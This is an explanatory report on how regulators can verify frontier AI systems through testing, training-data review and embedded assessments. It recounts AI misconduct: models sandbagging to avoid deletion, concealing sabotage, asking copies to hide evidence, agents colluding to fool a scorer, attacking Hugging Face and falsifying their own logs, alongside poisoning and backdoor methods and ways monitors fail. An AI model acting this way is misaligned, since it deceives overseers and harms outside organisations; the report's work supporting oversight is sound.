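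To see why, call the true failure rate p. If each trial is an independent random draw from the requests that matter, the chance of a clean trial is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent upper bound, the tester rules out any value of p that would make such a clean run rarer than 5 percent. The largest value that survives satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np is about 3, and:

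p ≈ 3/n

If a model gets through 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 percent. A model that fails one request in a hundred would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the tester would need 30,000 clean trials.

The approximation is rough when there are only a few trials, but the exact equation still works, and it applies to capabilities as well as refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten attempts at the harder network simulation, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 26 percent.

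Testers can easily overstate n. If 300 requests consist of 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the model treats all ten wordings alike, the tester has only 30 independent trials and the bound is about 10 percent. The requests also have to come from the population the tester wants to draw conclusions about. A sample of what ordinary users type supports conclusions only about ordinary users.

Attackers search for prompts that work instead of sampling at random. If a safeguard fails on one phrasing in a million, a tester who tries 300 random phrasings will almost certainly see no failure. But an attacker who finds that phrasing by studying refusals and adjusting can reuse and share it, so for that attacker the failure rate is close to 100 percent. Each attempt also builds on the ones before it, so the trials are not independent and the derivation no longer holds.

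Even an unskilled attacker is more likely to succeed with more attempts. If a safeguard fails at random 1 percent of the time, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting past it at least once. With 300 tries, the chance is 95 percent.

A regulator could apply the formula to teams instead of requests by hiring several comparable teams, giving each the same time and access, and counting how many broke through. But few such teams exist. The four private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 found weaknesses, which OpenAI addressed before launch. Even if all four had failed to break it, the exact upper bound on the chance that a fifth team like them would succeed would still have been 53 percent.

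Testing can't rule out new attacks, so OpenAI keeps red-teaming its models after release and has a team to respond to new ones. Continuous testing suits a product that changes, but there is no point at which a regulator can say the developer has passed.

### Models at work before the test

A developer's staff may use a model for a while before outside testers receive it, so a test of the final checkpoint comes too late to prevent incidents during that use. When METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI had already collected incidents from its monitoring of internal use, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

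METR's January 2025 note *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* calls pre-release testing an inadequate framework for managing AI risk, because a developer could lose control of a powerful model, or have it stolen, without selling access to it.

Testing earlier checkpoints would help, and the recommendations that California's governor announced in November include independent testing throughout training. But testing a checkpoint doesn't show how closely staff watch the model while it works. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore starts with the developer's internal incidents and assesses whether its agents could get away with serious harm. METR staff have also spent three weeks at a time attacking the internal monitoring systems of OpenAI and Anthropic, which requires far more access than a pre-release test.

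### When the model recognises the test

Like the cars that detected an emissions test, a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is probably being tested. Specialists call this recognition "evaluation awareness". *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple statistical tool could separate test prompts from real-use prompts using only the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

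Newer models often raise the possibility in their reasoning that they are being tested. On 2 December 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its pre-release tests. In 96 percent of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

Other measurements are much lower. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports Anthropic's result for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026), discusses the figure Anthropic obtained for Mythos 5.2 with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. OpenAI published the results for its own models, including results from Apollo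 Research, an organisation that tests models for deception.

| Model | Tester | What the tester counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test | About 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a choice | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release | AISI | Runs in which the model considered whether it was in a test | 96% |
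| GPT-5.5, a checkpoint | Apollo Research | Samples in which the model put into words that it might be in an alignment test | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo Research | The same | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | Runs of two sabotage tests in which the model showed awareness | 3.2% and 9% |

These figures can't be compared directly, because the testers counted different things in different situations. A drop from one model to the next can also mislead. Apollo warns that GPT-5.6 Sol may be less aware of tests than its predecessor, or may only show its awareness less often.

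A model's awareness of testing could hide a high failure rate behind a clean result. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises that it might be in a test, but otherwise misbehaves in 10 percent of runs. If it recognises this in 96 percent of test runs, it will misbehave in only 0.4 percent of all test runs, and 300 runs will come out clean about 30 percent of the time. The 3/n rule would then put the failure rate at 1 percent or less, even though the rate is 10 percent when the model does not recognise a possible test.

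Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. A model can consider that possibility and then reject it, or carry on as it would have anyway. A regulator would need to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of this.

There is some evidence that a model's beliefs about its situation can change what it does. In a 2025 test by OpenAI and Apollo, a hidden note warned that OpenAI would delete models that scored well in chemistry. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recounts that the o3 model worked out the right answers, then deliberately gave enough wrong ones to fail. This behaviour, called sandbagging, can make capability tests unreliable too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) therefore covers deliberate underperformance in its assessment of weapons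 risk. But when Apollo gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer wrongly, the model's accuracy did not drop. In another Apollo test, the model was completely wrong about the evaluation's purpose in roughly 70 percent of the samples where it appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

Bad behaviour in a test is good evidence of a flaw in the model. In the July incident, Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation for AISI and found that the model's justifications did not hold up. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence, whatever the model's reasoning about simulations.

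Good behaviour in a test deserves less weight. AISI found no spontaneous sabotage of safety research by Anthropic's Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7, but would not conclude that the models were safe, because they might have recognised the test and AISI had tried only a limited number of scenarios. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR might worry more if future models showed much less overt misbehaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

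One way testers respond is to start the model partway through a bad act. AISI placed GPT-5.6 Sol in research sessions where sabotage had already begun, and the model actively continued it in about 1 percent of them. In 76 percent of those cases, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but did not disclose it to the user. AISI has also tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

Another reply is to make the test resemble real use. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer to each, and used an automated system to count the answers that broke its rules. It predicted, for example, about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 turns. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the predicted violation rates with the model's actual rates. They typically differed by a factor of about 1.2.

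The 3/n bound suits this method well, at least for users who let OpenAI train on their data, because the conversations are a random sample of real use. The method gives little information about determined attackers or about models working for hours as agents. An outside verifier would also need access to users' conversations, which raises privacy problems that a test with invented prompts avoids.

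A third reply is to use white-box access, which the EU's AI Office could probably demand, to look for awareness that a model does not put into words. Anthropic's 43 percent figure for Mythos 5.2 comes from this kind of examination, though Anthropic was examining its own model.

Apollo Research (2026) says that reading the chain of thought is a main way for outside evaluators to detect awareness under today's voluntary arrangements. It expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness. AISI's monitors caught misconduct by GPT-5.6 Sol much more reliably when they could read its reasoning as well as its actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) warns that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

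Training may be part of the cause. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought of Mythos and Opus 4.7, which may have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor. A tester who relies on a model's reasoning needs to check the developer's training records to see whether this has happened.

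## What can a review of training data show?

Some compliance claims are about how a model was trained, for example that the developer used only lawful data or removed dangerous material. Testers can look for signs of a violation in the finished model, but the direct evidence is in the training data and the records of how the developer used it. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, teams that could search the training data found a model's hidden objective, and a team without that access did not.

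Nobody can read all of a model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used about 410 million web documents to train research models far smaller than a frontier model. A reviewer therefore starts with the developer's records, then searches and samples the data.

### What a reviewer examines

A reviewer should first ask for an inventory of data sources. For each source, the developer should be able to show where the data came from, when it collected them and what licence or other legal basis it relies on. The reviewer can compare the inventory with invoices, download logs and the contents of the company's storage. A folder of books missing from the inventory would be a strong lead.

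Developers also filter their data. Regulators will struggle to assess a written policy of removing weapons material without the filtering program, its error rates, and random samples of both the documents it removed and those it kept. From these samples, they can estimate how much harmless text the filter discards and see what weapons material it misses.

For human feedback, the reviewer reads the raters' instructions and a sample of their ratings. If the instructions told raters to prefer confident answers, for example, the model may have learned to present uncertain answers as certain. For reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program scores its attempts, the reviewer examines the tasks, the scoring programs and the attempts that scored well.

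### Public summaries

The EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but not the data itself. Under a template the European Commission issued in July 2025, developers name the large public datasets they used, list the web domains that supplied the most text (generally the top 10 percent), and describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" that covers the sources or owners of the data and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material.

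These summaries let a publisher see whether its website is on the list, and they give a verifier a statement to try to disprove. They don't show whether a filter worked. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. A reviewer needs the data, or at least samples, to find out whether such a description is true.

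### Illegal, copyrighted and leaked material

LAION-5B is a public index of nearly six billion captioned images on the web, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 3,226 entries pointed to suspected child sexual abuse material, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. Thiel used an existing classifier's scores to pick out likely entries, then compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images. LAION withdrew the dataset, removed 2,236 links and released the cleaned version in August 2024.

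Red-teaming would have been a poor substitute, because prompting a model to make such images can itself be a crime, and an image generator can produce things that were never in its training data. Random sampling would also have been unreliable. Only about one entry in 1.8 million was suspected, so a reviewer who looked at a million random entries would more likely than not have seen none.

The text of a copyrighted book may not show whether the developer obtained it lawfully. In June 2025 a US federal judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, and so was scanning books it had bought, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The same words could come from a lawful scan or a pirated file, so the reviewer also needs receipts and download logs. Personal data raise a similar problem. Software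 can find many names, addresses and identity numbers, but only the developer's records can show what legal basis the developer had for using them.

Reviewers can also search the training data for leaked test questions. If a model was trained on a capability test's questions, its score overstates what it can do. A developer could also pass a safety test by training its model to refuse the exact questions the regulator asks, even if the model doesn't reliably refuse similar ones. Searching for exact wording is easy but misses translations and paraphrases, so the regulator should also keep some questions secret.

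### Has the developer removed dangerous knowledge?

O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, tested whether filtering training data can prevent a model from learning about a dangerous subject. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text with most documents on weapons-relevant biology removed.

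A program first searched each document for 6,178 technical terms and kept those that contained fewer than two, about 92 percent of the total. The strict filter removed the rest, while a milder one sent them to a small language model that classified whether their content was dangerous. Even the version that used both steps throughout added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

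The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology used as a safer stand-in for weapons knowledge. They dropped every question that three other models could all answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, where guessing would score 25 percent, the unfiltered model got 43 percent right and the strictly filtered model 35 percent. In a harder format that hid the alternative answers, the unfiltered model scored 36 percent and the filtered model 24 percent, no better than chance. On general tests, the filtered model's average score was only half a percentage point lower than the unfiltered model's.

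O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the relevant science. The models resisted substantially through 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as the best protections added after training had withstood. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good material to train on. The dataset they used and its test questions had cost their makers more than $200,000.

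Filtering the training data did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A regulator who confirmed that a developer had filtered its data therefore could not conclude that the model was safe with a web search tool.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. In other researchers' work, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Their own models were small, were not chatbots and answered only test questions, so the results may not carry over to a frontier model.

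A later paper, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), combined filtering with training steps that suppress the unwanted knowledge. With one-billion-parameter models, restoring a model's grasp of medical text to that of an unfiltered model took over 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. A reviewer who looked only at the data would miss this protection, because the suppression happens in the training program.

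### How good is the filter?

In tests, the term list from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of the dangerous documents. If a billion-document collection included a million dangerous ones, a filter that good would still miss 20,000 of them.

The same list also flagged a lot of harmless text. In one test set, only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were dangerous. That share would be lower on the web, because dangerous documents are far rarer there than in the test set, where they made up more than a third. In the real training data, the list flagged 8.4 percent of documents. The researchers then added the second step, set to remove only documents that it scored as more likely dangerous than not. Together, the two steps removed 0.94 percent of documents, so by that measure roughly nine in ten of the documents the list flagged were harmless.

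A regulator should therefore ask for error rates measured on a random sample of the developer's own data, judged by experts. Most of the expert-labelled examples behind the *Deep Ignorance* filter were scientific papers. The researchers added versions rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, but a filter built this way may still do worse on forum posts or text in other languages.

### Practice tasks that reward cheating

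Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so if the scoring program gives full marks for a trick, the model learns the trick. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model in training had learned to end a coding exercise before all the tests of its code could run and still get credit.

A reviewer can look for such faults without knowing what the model will do. The reviewer can submit an empty or deliberately wrong answer to each scoring program and see whether it passes, or read the highest-scoring attempts, especially those that were unusually short or changed the test files. The reviewer can also rescore a sample with a stricter program or a human expert, and investigate the tasks where the two scores differ most.

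A review of training data would have been useful for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated so often that METR could not reliably measure its ability. Outside testers could count how often it cheated, but they would have needed the training data to find out which practice tasks, if any, had encouraged it. Reviewers could also tell from the scoring rules whether a developer had trained against a model's written reasoning.

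Sampling gives some assurance here, because faulty tasks may be fairly common. If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen tasks and finds no faults, the 3/n rule puts the faulty share at no more than about 1 percent. But a model may practise each task many times, and nobody has established how small a faulty share is harmless. The reviewer also needs the developer to save the model's attempts as they happen, because the model produces this part of its training data during training.

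### 250 documents among a billion

An outsider can plant harmful training data, a tactic called poisoning. One aim is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. A red-teamer is unlikely to find a backdoor by chance, because the model behaves normally without the phrase.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size they tested, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models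 harder to poison.

Making a model produce gibberish is not very dangerous in itself. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted this way survives later safety training, and in a related experiment, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor. However, they got models to comply with harmful requests by poisoning the later training directly. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when they increased the clean examples a hundredfold. Outside contractors often supply data for this stage, so a reviewer should ask who they are and how the developer checks their work.

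Reading a random sample is a poor way to find so few documents. Suppose a reviewer draws a million documents at random from a billion, of which 250 are poisoned. Each poisoned document has one chance in a thousand of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all of them is:

(1 − 0.001)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

The reviewer would therefore have only about a 22 percent chance of drawing at least one poisoned document. A 95 percent chance would require a sample of about 12 million documents. At a minute each, reading them would take one person about a hundred years of full-time work, and that person would still have to recognise a poisoned document on reading it.

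Random samples work far better for finding common problems than rare ones. If one document in a thousand came from a source the developer had no right to use, a sample of 3,000 would include at least one of those documents about 95 percent of the time.

For rare problems, a targeted search works better if the reviewer knows what to look for, because software can scan every document. The poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues all contained the same trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A full scan for garbled text, or for odd phrases that recur in unrelated documents, would probably have found them. Souly and colleagues also note that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, so the defender can adapt the search.

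A reviewer can also focus on sources that strangers can edit. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text that a training set takes from Wikipedia. Another approach is to trace a worrying ability back to the text that taught it. *Bergson*, a 2026 paper on software for this purpose, reports that in a test with biosecurity questions, removing the text that the software scored highest worsened the model's performance 21 times as much as removing text at random.

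These searches can still fail against a careful attacker. *TraceGuard* (2026), which studies models trained on images and text, points out that filters usually evaluate one example at a time, while a poisoning attack depends on the combined effect of many. Each poisoned example can therefore look much like a clean one.

### Traits in data that look harmless

Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger problem in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, so a person reading the remaining data would have seen only numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on that data. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than it had before training.

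Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, so a hidden trait might spread this way from one model to another. In the original experiments, however, the effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different model families.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found subliminal learning even more fragile. It occurred when they trained a small add-on to the student, a technique called LoRA that uses less computing power, but not when they trained all of the student's weights. It also depended on the standing instructions given before the conversation. In one setup, a student named the wolf in 50 percent of its answers when those instructions matched the ones used in training, up from 9 percent before training, but in only 13 percent when it had no instructions.

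*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result. A related method passed hidden preferences between different models despite 11 defences applied to the data. The paper recommends also checking where data came from and auditing the trained model.

The two results come from different methods, so the fragility of the first doesn't mean the second is harmless. Nobody has shown how often hidden traits spread in ordinary commercial training. Reading a batch of synthetic data isn't enough to rule out a hidden trait, but a reviewer can at least ask which model wrote it, what instructions that model had, and whether testers had found problems with the model.

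### Is this the data that the developer used?

A dishonest developer could show the verifier a clean dataset and train on a different one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to catch this. The developer gives the verifier a training transcript, which contains the data, the training program and a series of checkpoints. The verifier tests whether the three are consistent with each other.

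First, the developer computes a hash of the data, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The hash determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the training data. A developer that later swapped in a cleaner dataset would get a different hash and a different order, which would not match the checkpoints.

The verifier next tests a checkpoint on the text supposedly used for training just before it was saved. A model does unusually well on text it was just trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. If the checkpoint shows no such advantage, the developer may have skipped that text or faked the checkpoint. The test needs only a small sample of the data, but it cannot detect text the developer secretly added, because the verifier doesn't know what text to try.

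To find additions, the verifier takes a checkpoint, repeats the next stretch of training and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. The two won't match exactly because of tiny hardware rounding differences, but undeclared data move the result further away than rounding does. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues could detect this when the developer had secretly added 5 percent of data from another source to a stretch of training.

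Repeating all of the training would cost as much as the original run, so the verifier repeats only some stretches of it. Suppose the run has 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 60 at random. The chance of repeating at least one falsified stretch is about 95 percent if the developer falsified 50, but 6 percent if it falsified only one. Large substitutions are therefore hard to hide, but Choi and colleagues concede that their method can miss small additions, including pirated works and backdoors. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the data do not exist before training starts.

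Later designs make cheating harder. *SciCheck* (2026) requires the developer to lock in hashes of its checkpoints before a random draw decides which stretches of training the verifier will repeat, so the developer can't prepare honest results for those stretches alone. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that links each recorded step of training to the one before. An auditor recomputes the dataset's hash, follows the chain of entries, and checks that the chain starts from the declared weights and ends at the model the developer claims to have trained. A regulator would also need to confirm that customers receive this same model.

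In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a program that signs a record of every update to the weights and repeats a few updates at random. A verifier with the model and the data can then check whether the developer used a particular document. That would help with a copyright complaint about a single book. The practical version relies on the developer being unable to tamper with the signing program, even though it runs on the developer's own computers.

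Cryptographers are working on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call a zero-knowledge proof of the full training process "prohibitively expensive" for models of this type. They offer a proof that takes less computation and shows how well a finished model predicts texts that the auditor chooses after the developer has fixed the weights.

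| Method | What the verifier can establish | Largest model in the tests | Cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | The declared data produced the model | 124 million parameters in the main tests, 1 billion in some | As little as 1.3% of the training computation, plus any repeated stretches | Small additions and reinforcement learning |
| Liu and Sharma | The developer did or did not use a given document | 2 billion parameters | Training takes up to 1.19 times as long | Depends on a tamper-resistant signing program |
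| Liang and colleagues | A fixed model achieves a stated result on chosen texts | 13 billion parameters | About two minutes for the parts of the calculation covered | Does not identify the training data |

All of these tests used models far smaller than frontier models. A regulator could still require developers to record hashes of their data before training and keep the checkpoints, because both take few resources and nobody can recreate a trustworthy record afterwards. Repeating parts of a frontier training run would be harder, since the verifier might need the same kind of computing cluster. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could repeat a part itself and save more checkpoints along the way, so that the segments between them are small enough for the verifier to repeat.

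### Reviewing data without taking a copy

Training data are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and they may contain users' conversations or other people's private information. A regulator that copied them would become a target for thieves. The simplest solution is for the reviewer to write a query, run it on the developer's machines, and take away only counts and a few excerpts. A search for known abuse images can work this way, because the reviewer brings only digital fingerprints of the images and nobody has to look at the images themselves.

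The reviewer has to trust that the developer ran the query honestly and on the right data. Hashes recorded before training help confirm that the data is right. To address the risk of a dishonest run, Choi and colleagues suggest using an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust.

Another option is a trusted execution environment, a sealed section of a processor that hides its contents even from the computer's owner and signs a statement of what software it ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes testing a model inside one and publishing the signed result. A data review could work similarly, hiding the developer's files from the reviewer and the reviewer's search terms from the developer.

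Sealing off a whole training run is much harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) describes the technology as better suited to checks on a single AI chip than to frontier training, which uses hundreds or thousands of chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can now protect data across several chips in one system, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a compromise in which ordinary chips do the heavy computing, while a sealed processor keeps the records and recomputes random samples of the work.

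Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually let auditors check training data without seeing it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first commits to a dataset and model. An auditor can later request a calculation on them and receive the result with a proof that it is correct. But if the calculation is a count of flagged documents, it is only as useful as the rule that flagged them, and an auditor who can't read any of the documents will struggle to notice a bad rule.

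*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) still describes confirming such information without direct access as an open problem. For now, a verifier will usually have to search a frontier developer's training data on the company's premises or inside its network, with help from staff who know where the data is kept.

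## What can people placed inside a developer see?

In an embedded assessment, outsiders spend days or months on a developer's premises. As well as training data, they check how engineers run experiments, monitor their models and decide what to do about warnings. Charnock and colleagues argue that these outsiders should have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or its senior alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as their developers intend.

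These assessors work under an agreement, so the company can refuse a request. An embedded official could enter the premises, compel people to hand over records and answer questions, and penalise a company that refused, much as bank and nuclear inspectors can. No law in force provides for such officials at AI developers, and the arrangements Anthropic and OpenAI have described publicly are with private assessors.

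### What presence adds

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the break-in at Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A rule requiring outside tests before release would not have applied to it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's.

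Much of the risk depends on the systems around a model, such as its permissions, internet access and monitoring. A developer could build a copy of these systems for outside testers, but the originals change constantly, and outsiders would struggle to verify that the copy matched. A copy is least useful for finding mistakes in the original. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems because test machines that should have been offline had internet access. A tester working on a correctly configured copy would not have found this mistake.

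Staff can also tell an assessor things nobody wrote down, such as which alerts the team has learned to ignore. The assessor can compare these accounts with the written policy and then check the logs. However, Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around an assessor, or move sensitive discussions to channels the assessor can't see.

Placing assessors inside a developer should also speed up the investigation of incidents. Outside investigators first arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after the period they were investigating had ended. Assessors who already had accounts, a contract and some knowledge of the systems could have started as soon as OpenAI discovered the attack.

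### Designing an assessment

Charnock and colleagues divide the design into seven choices.

| Choice | Options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' permissions and containment; model alignment | At least these three |
| Information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, on a par with senior staff who do similar work |
| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
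| Timing, if not continuous | At the company's invitation; on a schedule; after set events; unannounced | Scheduled, with extra visits after major events |
| Terms | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agreement on all four before work starts |
| Public disclosure | Nothing; a statement that the assessment took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
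| Escalation | No procedure; a senior employee; the board; a government body | The employee first, then the board, and government if both fail |

To assess monitoring, assessors would check whether the monitors cover the agents that matter and reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether someone reviews the flags. To test containment, they could tell a capable model to try to escape from the sealed environment the company actually uses, then see how long staff take to notice. Charnock and colleagues know of no embedded assessment that has yet tested containment.

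For alignment, the main advantage of working inside the company is access to checkpoints from the middle of training. During one stage of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent. Misbehaviour can also increase during training and then become hidden if the model learns to describe its plans in innocent terms, so the released model may show no trace of it. Assessors also have reason not to rely on the company's own tests. Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in a model it calls Hacker-Opus, although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

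Assessors who kept to these three areas would have had little reason to look at the feedback platforms where Anthropic's bioweapons filter was off. Charnock and colleagues want the scope to widen over time so that assessors can find problems nobody thought to list. Until then, a regulator should not treat a clean assessment of internal agents as evidence that safeguards on other channels work.

A fixed period inside a developer is easy to plan, but it can end while important questions are still open. A flexible period lasts until the assessors have completed an agreed set of tests, although they and the developer may disagree about when that is. Continuous presence lets assessors return to a fix months later to see whether it still works. It also gives them time to become friendly with the people they are checking, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that the assessors' co-workers based elsewhere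 should periodically review the findings.

If assessors come only when the company invites them, the company can choose times when it expects a good result. Assessments triggered by events such as a serious incident or a large jump in capability reduce that freedom, but outsiders often can't see these events and rely on the company to report them. Unannounced visits come closest to showing normal working conditions, but they are hard to arrange at an AI developer, where an assessor may need vetting, a company laptop and an escort before seeing anything useful.

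The agreement should let assessors request access that nobody foresaw they would need, and require the company to explain any refusal. It should also include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue assessors for good-faith work within the agreed scope. Without one, an assessor might avoid an aggressive test or soften a conclusion for fear of a lawsuit.

Charnock and colleagues would let the developer redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the assessors would state whether the redactions affect their conclusions. The escalation procedure determines whether a regulator hears about a serious problem. If it requires assessors to report only to the board, they could report that the company had broken the law without the regulator finding out.

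### Six days at OpenAI

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. According to Charnock and colleagues, this was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, and it uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The second took place at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

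According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent has to exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents looking for a way to cheat on them noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages and turned the store into a message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but by 13 July about 1,200 of them had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

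Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They did not simply submit them, because they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built that check. The agents organised large projects to fool the scorer, and one agent handed out work to hundreds of others. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face that grew out of these projects. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

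OpenAI and the investigators planned a single two-day visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. In their first private report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the datasets, so OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they pointed out that the transcripts were incomplete, and they returned on 15 and 16 August to work with a fuller set.

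On the third visit, the investigators corrected a mistake. They had taken the word "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, for a stage in one of the projects, but it usually referred to the agent that was handing out the work. If they had published after the first visit, they might have misdescribed how the agents organised themselves.

By the end, the investigators had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. METR took no payment, but the team used roughly $400,000 in API credits supplied by OpenAI, or about $22,000 for each day an investigator spent on site. The transcripts were so long that the team had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

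The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In roughly 7 percent of those the team evaluated, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. All the cases the team found were small in scale, but an inspector who relies on a company's logs should still ask whether the agents under investigation could have altered them.

Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. Some of the agents' communication took place on other message boards and was missing from the datasets. OpenAI also set the scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July and left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and repairs. The investigation therefore provides a lot of information about what the agents did, but does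 not assess whether OpenAI responded well or whether its repairs work.

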